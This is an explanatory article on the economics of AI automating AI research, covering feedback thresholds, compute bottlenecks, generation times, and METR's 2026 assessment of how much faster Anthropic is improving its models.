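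But the 9% is an average, and the effect has probably been growing. If, for instance, all of the gain had come from the last eight of the sixteen points, the recent rate would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on *r*. With an *r* of 2, it would fall from 15% to about 8%, and the 9% average would exceed it. The calculation is reasonable evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself for most of 2025, but much weaker evidence about late 2026. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill, another of the nine, described the calculation as very loose and a first draft, and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

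### Feedback that fades

Even if the product rises above 1, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others, which could cause "growth spurts". Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage a thousand times more efficient would cut the total computing power needed by just under half, and further progress would depend almost entirely on the other stage. A spurt also ends when AI approaches a natural limit. If a program already runs its chips at 50% of their maximum speed, no improvement can more than double its efficiency.

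The loop of AI improving AI software might also accelerate without affecting much outside it. Improving training programs is a narrow skill with clear scores, and AI could get far better at it without improving as much at work where good data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. They expect it first in fields such as software and mathematics, where results are easy to check.

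A loop can also regain strength through revenue, because more capable AI earns more money to spend on chips and data, which improve AI further. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, applies this reasoning to the whole economy. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive once AI can do 13% of the tasks in every sector, and automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary production. In one illustrative case, output becomes infinite within six years.

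The 13% figure rests on the assumption that enough AI labour on some tasks can make up for slow growth in the others. Tadepalli's model includes the bottleneck that this assumption removes. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, and explain that AI would have to keep taking over new tasks quickly to overcome them. They also find that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach explosive growth, so the low threshold is compatible with a very gradual takeoff.

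### Measurements that would narrow the range

Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast software efficiency is improving at the leading companies would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all other inputs together. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none had an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

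The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year for all methods combined. If research effort triples each year, these rates imply *r* values of 0.4 and 2.1. AI companies could narrow this range by publishing how much computing power they used to train their recent models, since outside estimates have become unreliable for models released after 2024.

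Research effort is just as hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to report how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. They found no public figures for the last, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than before, the same rate of progress implies a lower *r*.

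A sudden increase in AI labour could also let researchers estimate *p* and β separately. When effort and software both grow at constant rates, even decades of data give only the ratio *p*/β. After a jump in effort, the immediate change in the rate of progress would show how large *p* is, and the speed at which the gain faded would show β. Researchers would need to measure software on a fixed set of tasks before and after the jump, and to account for any new chips that arrived at the same time.

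Companies could separate the two causes by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, with AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. Ho and Whitfill propose similar trials, and tests of how much past progress came from better data instead of better algorithms. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little, a high *r* estimated from past data would be little help in predicting progress at a company that has plenty of AI labour but no additional chips.

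## Limits from computing power and from the time each cycle takes

People who expect a gradual takeoff most often cite two limits, computing power and time. A company with plenty of AI researchers would still have to test their ideas by training models, which takes both, so adding researchers without adding chips may do little to speed up progress. And if each generation of AI takes months to build, it can't help build the next one until those months have passed.

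### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a constant-elasticity function. For AI research the inputs are compute, *K*, and human or AI labour, *L*. If both have equal weight, the pace of progress is

*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well labour and compute can make up for a shortage of each other. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for fewer experiments by thinking harder about each one, and the pace keeps rising as labour grows. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute sets a ceiling on the pace, however much labour the company adds.

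Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1, and labour then grows tenfold while compute stays fixed. With good substitution (σ = 2), the pace becomes (½ + ½√10)² = 4.3. With poor substitution (σ = 0.5), it becomes 1/(½ + ½ × 1/10) = 1.8. The table adds some values of σ in between and much larger increases in labour.

| σ | ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
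| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* sets σ to exactly 1 when calculating effective returns of about 0.3. A lower σ would make a software intelligence explosion even less likely, and a higher one would make it more likely.

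A ceiling on the speed of progress does not by itself make takeoff gradual. At σ = 0.83, progress could still become up to 32 times as fast. It would then slow because improvements would get harder to find and the company could not offset this by adding labour.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations from DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Their method assumes that companies try to keep costs down. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company should therefore buy more compute per employee, and σ measures how strongly it responds. If wages double relative to the price of compute and the company doubles its compute per employee, σ is 1.

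When Whitfill and Wu measured compute directly, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour a very good substitute for compute. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

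The same choices can lead to both estimates. Suppose the price of a computation halves while wages stay the same, and a company responds by using six times as much compute per employee. That strong response to a lower price makes labour and compute look like good substitutes. But suppose the company's largest training runs also become six times as big. An experiment at the new largest size costs three times as much as one at the old largest size did, yet the company runs as many per employee as before. It has not replaced expensive experiments with labour, so labour and compute look like poor substitutes.

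The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, Whitfill and Wu show that automating research would lead to an explosion only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. They consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then have set one off.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues instead cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both estimates,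 especially the one for large experiments.

Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with different data and assumptions. The estimate for large experiments stayed near or below zero, but the estimate for compute fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe this result as similar to the others, although, unlike the others, it is below 1 and so implies a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

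### Smaller and cheaper experiments

Most estimates of σ from other industries are below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses an Epoch AI argument that uses 0.7, a value measured in American manufacturing. At that value, unlimited AI labour would make progress only about five times as fast.

Forethought objects that in such studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, whereas AI could change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median. Their median guess was six times faster. These are good reasons not to rely on the manufacturing figure, but they don't provide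 a better estimate.

AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model and extrapolate the result, which is harder to do in a factory. Scaling laws already make this possible for some methods. But the most valuable ideas may not work on small models. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research at the University of Chicago's XLab which found that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and confirm. One such improvement is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

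Forethought replies that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Researchers could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments of nearly that size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence that the number of large experiments was not the main limit over that period. It could become the main limit later, because companies may have been short of researchers until now, and AI would remove that shortage.

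More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If training efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. But the company can also use the improvement to train a more capable model on the same chips. As Chan and colleagues point out, the number of experiments it can run at, say, 1% of the size of its largest run then stays the same. Efficiency therefore relieves the shortage of computing power only if researchers can keep learning from models that fall further behind the best ones.

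### Choosing better experiments

Researchers can also save compute by choosing their experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. The team gave AI models eight research problems, such as choosing text for pretraining. The same coding agent always ran the experiments, while the tested model designed them and interpreted the results. Each attempt could use one AI chip for up to 40 hours. The team also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best expert result on each problem as the standard.

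A model's compute multiplier is the compute the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half as much compute as the expert. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If a multiplier of 2.3 carried over to large-scale research, a company could more than double its effective supply of compute for experiments without buying more chips.

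The models' final scores rose much more slowly. Measured relative to the experts' scores, they doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which models reach results that people can also reach is therefore improving faster than their ability to exceed those results. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature.

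In another test, Claude Opus 5.0 was made to think more while its experiments ran. The model and the chip stayed the same, so this is close to a direct test of whether labour can replace compute. The extra thinking made the model 1.38 times as efficient with compute, but the 95% range is 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero. It also raised the total cost by 53%.

These problems were easier to learn from than much of the work at an AI company, because a program could usually score a result in under ten minutes. When the team hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, but with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Experiments on a single chip also can't show whether a choice that works well at small scale will still work well in a run on thousands of chips.

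Jaffe and Sherburn added their result to the nine economists' calculation, which had left out AI's skill at choosing experiments. If AI directed all the experiments and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself across most of the range of values the economists consider plausible for the benefit of smarter AI researchers. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. These results assume that AI's skill at choosing experiments improves as fast in large-scale research as it did on the eight problems.

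Forethought thinks that σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would therefore become a serious limit only late in an explosion. Based on the table, where σ falls in that range could matter somewhat earlier, since 1,000 times the labour would make progress 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83 but 32 times as fast at σ = 1. Forethought tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still described the evidence on compute as mixed.

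### Generation time

The growth formula used to define *r* treats progress as continuous, as if every improvement sped up research immediately. In practice, a company has to build an improved AI before that AI can do research, so progress comes in cycles. The length of a cycle is called the generation time, a term Ord borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Microphone feedback has a generation time too. If the microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps, one each time the sound makes the trip.

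Ord uses this idea to work out when growth would approach a vertical asymptote, a date by which ability would pass every finite level. This requires two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over an endless series of cycles.
- Ability would pass every limit if the cycles continued forever.

If the cycles take 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, they add up to two years, and the first condition holds. But if they take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit, even though each cycle is shorter than the last. Generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero quickly enough to keep the total finite. If it can never fall below some minimum, even one second, an asymptote is impossible, because only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

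The next table compares two made-up processes that both start with an ability of 2. In the first, every cycle takes six months and squares the AI's ability. In the second, each cycle takes half as long as the one before but adds only 1 to the AI's ability.

| Cycles completed | Fixed time: months elapsed | Fixed time: ability | Shrinking time: months elapsed | Shrinking time: ability |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
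| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 256 | 10.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 24 | 65,536 | 11.25 | 6 |
| 5 | 30 | 4.3 billion | 11.6 | 7 |

Only the process with shrinking cycles has an asymptote, at month 12, but this may mean little in practice. That process completes its tenth cycle with less than nine hours of the year left, and by then it has reached an ability of only 12. Its next cycles would have to take about four hours, then two, then one. The process with fixed cycles passes 65,000 in two years, with no cycle shorter than six months.

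### Faster than exponential, but without an asymptote

Growth with fixed cycles belongs to a class that Ord thinks other researchers have neglected. It is faster than exponential because its doubling time keeps falling, from six months in the first cycle to three in the second and one and a half in the third. The usual growth formula misses this class because all faster-than-exponential growth in that formula leads to a vertical asymptote.

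Other continuous formulas do allow such growth, for example if the growth rate rises with the logarithm of ability:

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*.

This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they can use one another's findings. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this formula to ones with an asymptote because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In continuous models, only a narrow range of formulas gives this result. When progress comes in separate cycles whose length can't shrink to zero, this result becomes the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth.

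Rising growth rates therefore don't show that an asymptote is approaching. Suppose an AI's ability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. After a year it would be about 310 times its starting level, but it would still be finite at every later date. Ord also concludes that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an asymptote, because that depends on how growth continues at levels nobody has observed. A measured feedback strength above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but it doesn't prove that one will happen.

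Whether growth is faster than exponential can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength, so their strength has grown roughly exponentially. Switching to a logarithm does not change whether growth has an asymptote, because a quantity and its logarithm grow past every limit at the same time.

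Some measures can also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. A measure of how long an AI can work before making a mistake becomes infinite when the AI stops making mistakes on the tested tasks, even though it might still be unable to do other kinds of work. Ord gives METR's measure of task length as an example.

### Growth when cycles reach their shortest length

Ord expects the time each cycle takes to fall until it reaches a minimum. If each cycle then multiplies ability by the same factor, growth settles at a faster exponential rate. Progress would start at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI shortened the cycles, continue for a while at the speed of automated research, and level off as ability approached its limit.

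Suppose each cycle doubles ability and takes a year. If AI shortens the cycle to one month but cannot shorten it further, ability grows 4,096-fold (2¹²) each year instead of doubling. Ord's argument against infinite growth is therefore only a weak reason to expect a gradual takeoff. He warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up, with a decade of ordinary progress every year, would bring many of the same dangers.

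### What sets the length of a cycle

Research loops differ greatly in how long each cycle takes. Ord estimates that an AI agent could redesign its own harness in seconds, that a company needs months to improve pretraining, and that engineers might need decades to replace the current method of printing circuits on chips. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its harness while the language model stays the same would probably soon run out of useful changes.

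For new language models, the longest step that AI can't easily speed up is probably the training run, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. If a six-month cycle consists of two months of research, three of training and one of testing, AI that does the research ten times as fast shortens the cycle only to 4.2 months. Training and testing still take four months, however many AI researchers the company adds.

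Better training methods could shorten the run itself. If a method reaches the same ability with a third of the compute, the three-month run takes one month, and the cycle in the example falls to 2.2 months. Ord discusses a version of this idea from Eth and Davidson, in which each generation of AI makes the next one faster to train. None of them expects this to continue indefinitely. A company also can't use the same efficiency gain both to finish sooner and to train a more capable model.

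Companies can avoid some long training runs by repeatedly improving an existing model, for example with further reinforcement learning or a better harness. Chan and colleagues consider this a possible way around the limit but say nobody knows how far it can go. If most progress came from such improvements, a cycle might take weeks. If a new pretrained model were needed after every few improvements, the long training run would still set the average pace.

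AI could shorten testing by writing test questions and grading many answers at once, but testing whether a model stays reliable through a month of work would still take about a month unless the model worked faster. Rules could also set a minimum length for each cycle. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluations before a company uses a new model internally. These evaluations would add time to each cycle unless the evaluators worked in parallel with the company.

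More chips would reduce only some of these delays. Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish running many experiments at once from running them one after another. More chips allow more experiments in each round, but researchers learn from the results only when the round ends. If each idea depends on the previous test's result, a company with ten times the chips may still need nearly as many rounds.

Chips improve through a much slower loop because new ones depend on years of manufacturing and construction. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who design faster computers and then run on them. If the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series of doublings would finish within four years. This example assumes that factories can speed up as much as the designers do. AI could design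 a chip sooner, but manufacturing it would still take time, so a takeoff within months would have to rely mostly on chips that existed when it began.

Ord recommends that AI companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiers. Tracking these times would show whether AI is shortening the whole cycle or only the research part.

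## Measurements of acceleration inside AI companies

Growth models need an estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research, and only the AI companies have the data to make one. For years, the public learned about this data mainly from what the companies chose to publish. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its data from inside the company.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment of Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which also includes measurements from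 pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026).

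METR published its conclusions on 5 November. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and test of success. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

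### An index built from many benchmarks

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of AI ability. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models often go from failing nearly every question to answering nearly all of them within a few years. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks. Its index gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, so that the expected score is

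1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A statistical fit finds the values that best match all the known scores. This puts an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they have no test in common.

Suppose a benchmark has a steepness of 0.1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, one that is 10 points better scores 73%, and one that is 30 points better scores 95%. Another 10 points of ability raise the score only to 98%, so a few faulty questions could hide the difference. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the ability of its newest models harder to estimate.

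Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio of the current rate of improvement to an earlier one is called the capability acceleration.

The recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one, at about half that rate, was about 15. On Epoch AI's index, a doubling of effective compute has corresponded to a gain of about 4.5 points. If Anthropic's version has the same scale, effective compute was growing about tenfold a year before October 2025 and has grown nearly ninetyfold a year since.

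### How much the estimate depends on METR's choices

Bot Mutiny also reports METR's alternative analyses, whose results range from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis, so it makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's earlier estimate, based only on public models, was about 1.7, and including unreleased models raises it to 1.9. The public data could also reflect a single jump in ability when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more capable line of Claude models, in spring 2026, with growth otherwise continuing at its old pace. A steeper trend would be a reason to expect further rapid progress over the following year, whereas a single jump would be little evidence either way. The later internal models score too high for a single jump to explain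 all of the increase.

*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart in several ways and suggests that there was both a jump with Mythos and faster growth afterward, at about 1.63 times the earlier rate. It also notes that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score within two points of them. These may be different versions of the same pretrained models as the public ones, in which case they add less evidence than separate models would.

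When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was. That would be a reason to lower the estimate of 1.9. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, making their scores a poorer guide to what the models can do. That would be a reason to keep the estimate.

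The baseline METR compared with 2026 was not a slow period, at least for the industry as a whole. It begins in March 2024, a month before the best scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about 90% faster. This matters because METR listed an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

### AI's share of the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI itself accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. On a simple reading, 80% of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, so if AI had contributed nothing new, Anthropic would now be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

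The attribution to AI is much harder to check than the acceleration itself. Progress sped up by about as much in 2024, when laboratories moved to reinforcement learning and AI still did little of their research. Progress can evidently almost double for other reasons, so attributing this acceleration to AI requires evidence about how Anthropic's researchers work, which METR saw but readers can't.

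Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. METR writes that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

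According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most important finding for takeoff, but it is among the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also admitted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

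### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. The next day, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimated this speedup as a labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

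It starts from the two sources of effective compute, which are training compute and better methods. Cotra assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so better methods have to supply all of the acceleration. If methods used to account for a share *s* of progress, they must now improve

(1 + *s*)/*s*

times as fast for total progress to double. This is 3 times if methods accounted for half of progress, and 2.5 times if they accounted for two thirds. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which the essay widens to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

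Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so if compute stays on its old trend, the rate of progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labour. On that assumption, a company needs 4 to 9 times the labour to improve methods 2 to 3 times as fast.

Finally, Cotra assumes that improvements get harder to find as researchers make them, and that faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Hiring continues at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the uplift needed would be perhaps 10, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models.

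Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, so that they think, read and type ten times as fast. Hiring ten times the staff would speed up work less, because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate. Anthropic probably could not have got the same effect however many people it hired.

The last assumption is the most demanding. Several growth models use rough figures in which research input and software efficiency both used to triple each year. On those figures, at 2.5 times the old pace, efficiency grows about 16-fold a year (3^2.5), and research input has to grow just as fast. Hiring and new chips still only triple research input, so AI has to supply the remaining factor of about five. Under the square-root rule, labour uplift has to increase 27-fold over the year to do that. Just to keep overall progress at twice its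 old pace, an uplift of 6 would have to reach 10 within about two months and pass 150 within a year. Either improvements are getting harder to find more slowly than those figures imply, or the present pace will be difficult to keep up.

The uplift needed at the start also depends on the square-root rule. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, gives labour slightly more weight, with an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, which lowers the required uplift from 4–9 to about 3.5–7.4. If compute is a tighter limit than either formula assumes, the required uplift is larger.

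### A challenge over research compute

Three weeks later, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) questioned how much of the acceleration was due to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Training compute could then stay on trend, as METR found, while compute for experiments grew faster than before.

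Under Greenblatt's formula, improving methods 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour if compute for experiments stays on trend, but only 2.5 times the labour if that compute also rises to 2.5 times its trend level. Tadepalli calculates that a similar adjustment for compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

This argument relies on inferring the additional compute from Anthropic's incentives, and others who have examined the same assessment believe that only labour accelerated. Even if AI deserves credit for compute that the company would not otherwise have found worth using, the distinction between labour and compute matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which the supply of chips stays fixed. A company can move chips from other uses to research for a while, but not indefinitely.

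### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra draws a striking conclusion. If the acceleration compounds through the research loop, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The table shows how much the results depend on whether the speedup compounds, and how quickly. In all three made-up cases, AI starts out improving at twice its old pace. In one case, the pace stays there. In another, it doubles each time AI makes what used to be two years of progress, and in the last, each time AI makes what used to be one year of progress.

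| Progress, in years at the old pace | Pace stays at twice the old one | Pace doubles every two years' worth | Pace doubles every year's worth |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 18 months | 11.3 months |
| 6 | 36 months | 21 months | 11.8 months |
| 10 | 60 months | 23 months | 12 months |

Ten years of progress takes one year in the fastest case and five in the slowest. METR's figure of 1.9 is consistent with every case, because it compares the average rates of two periods and does not show whether the rate was still rising at the end of the second. The evidence for a rising rate comes mainly from how researchers now work, and Anthropic redacted much of that evidence.

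The extrapolation would fail if the labour uplift stopped growing, for instance because the remaining work needed human judgement, or if additional labour stopped helping. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold acceleration, achieved mostly through labour, rules out the strictest view of compute bottlenecks, in which the slowest-growing input sets the pace. It does not rule out a bottleneck that takes effect later. The most useful new methods may also appear only when companies train larger models, in which case progress would slow once training compute stopped growing. Each generation also takes time to train, so the end of the fastest case, which fits the last six years of progress into about three weeks, can't be taken literally.

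Davidson concludes that the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. Davidson reasons that a modest rise in ability brought a large increase in research labour, so the effect of ability on labour is much stronger than previously thought. The effect of labour on total research effort also looks somewhat stronger, and the effect of effort on further ability a little stronger.

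Davidson adds that there is a case for acceleration even if AI contributed little to the faster progress. The most likely alternative explanation is that improvements became easier to find, which strengthens the last link. This argument holds for the period that METR studied. But improvements may be easy to find only temporarily, as when companies first began to scale up reinforcement learning, and the feedback loop would need them to stay easy to find. Davidson expects AI progress to become two to three times faster once AI fully automates research, even if it does not keep accelerating after that.

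### Anthropic's own figures

In June 2026, five months before METR's assessment, Anthropic published several internal measurements in *When AI builds itself*. They differ widely.

| Measurement | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times as much |
| Employees' estimates of their own output, compared with having no AI | March 2026 | 4 times as much (median of 130) |
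| Speed-up of a small training program by Claude | May 2025 to April 2026 | From 3 times to 52 times |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | November 2025 to May 2026 | From 26% to 76% |
| Claude's suggested next step beats the researcher's | November 2025 to April 2026 | From 51% to 64% of cases |

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it ignores the quality of the code. Some of the code also does work that nobody would have done without Claude. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years.

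The 52-fold speed-up depends on how much the starting program could be improved, so it does not mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times as fast. It is more informative when compared with the work of a skilled researcher, who needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times faster. A weakness of the success rate on coding tasks is that another copy of Claude judges the sessions.

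For the test of next steps, Anthropic looked for moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, then picked the better of Claude's suggestion and the researcher's choice. This selection favours the models, because the researcher had made a mistake in all 129 moments. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is now better than the researchers'.

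### Why self-reports run high

The fourfold estimate attracted the most criticism. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, taken literally, the estimate means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having employees who do everything four times as fast without them, including meetings and thinking. The essay called this very unlikely. It estimated, with low confidence, that the tools made employees about 1.55 times as productive overall, and 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

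People find it hard to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial is little evidence of today's productivity, but it is still a reason to doubt people's estimates. Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below four.

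A survey's design can add to the error. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company had used in its February risk report to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR found that the survey offered little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the question wording could influence the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

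METR later ran its own, larger survey, in which 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers described how they used AI tools at work between February and April 2026, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. A larger sample reduces random error, but the average will still be too high if most people overestimate their gains.

METR has also tried to avoid self-reports. In February 2026, Amy Deng analysed 5,305 records of METR's own technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to see whether they could put an upper limit on the gain. Such records can't easily give more than an upper limit, because people hand an agent many tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

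### How eight, four and two can describe the same company

These figures measure different stages of the same process, so they conflict less than they seem to. A gain at one stage usually leads to a smaller gain at the next, because code is only part of what researchers produce, research labour is only one of the things that improve methods, and better methods are only one source of more capable models.

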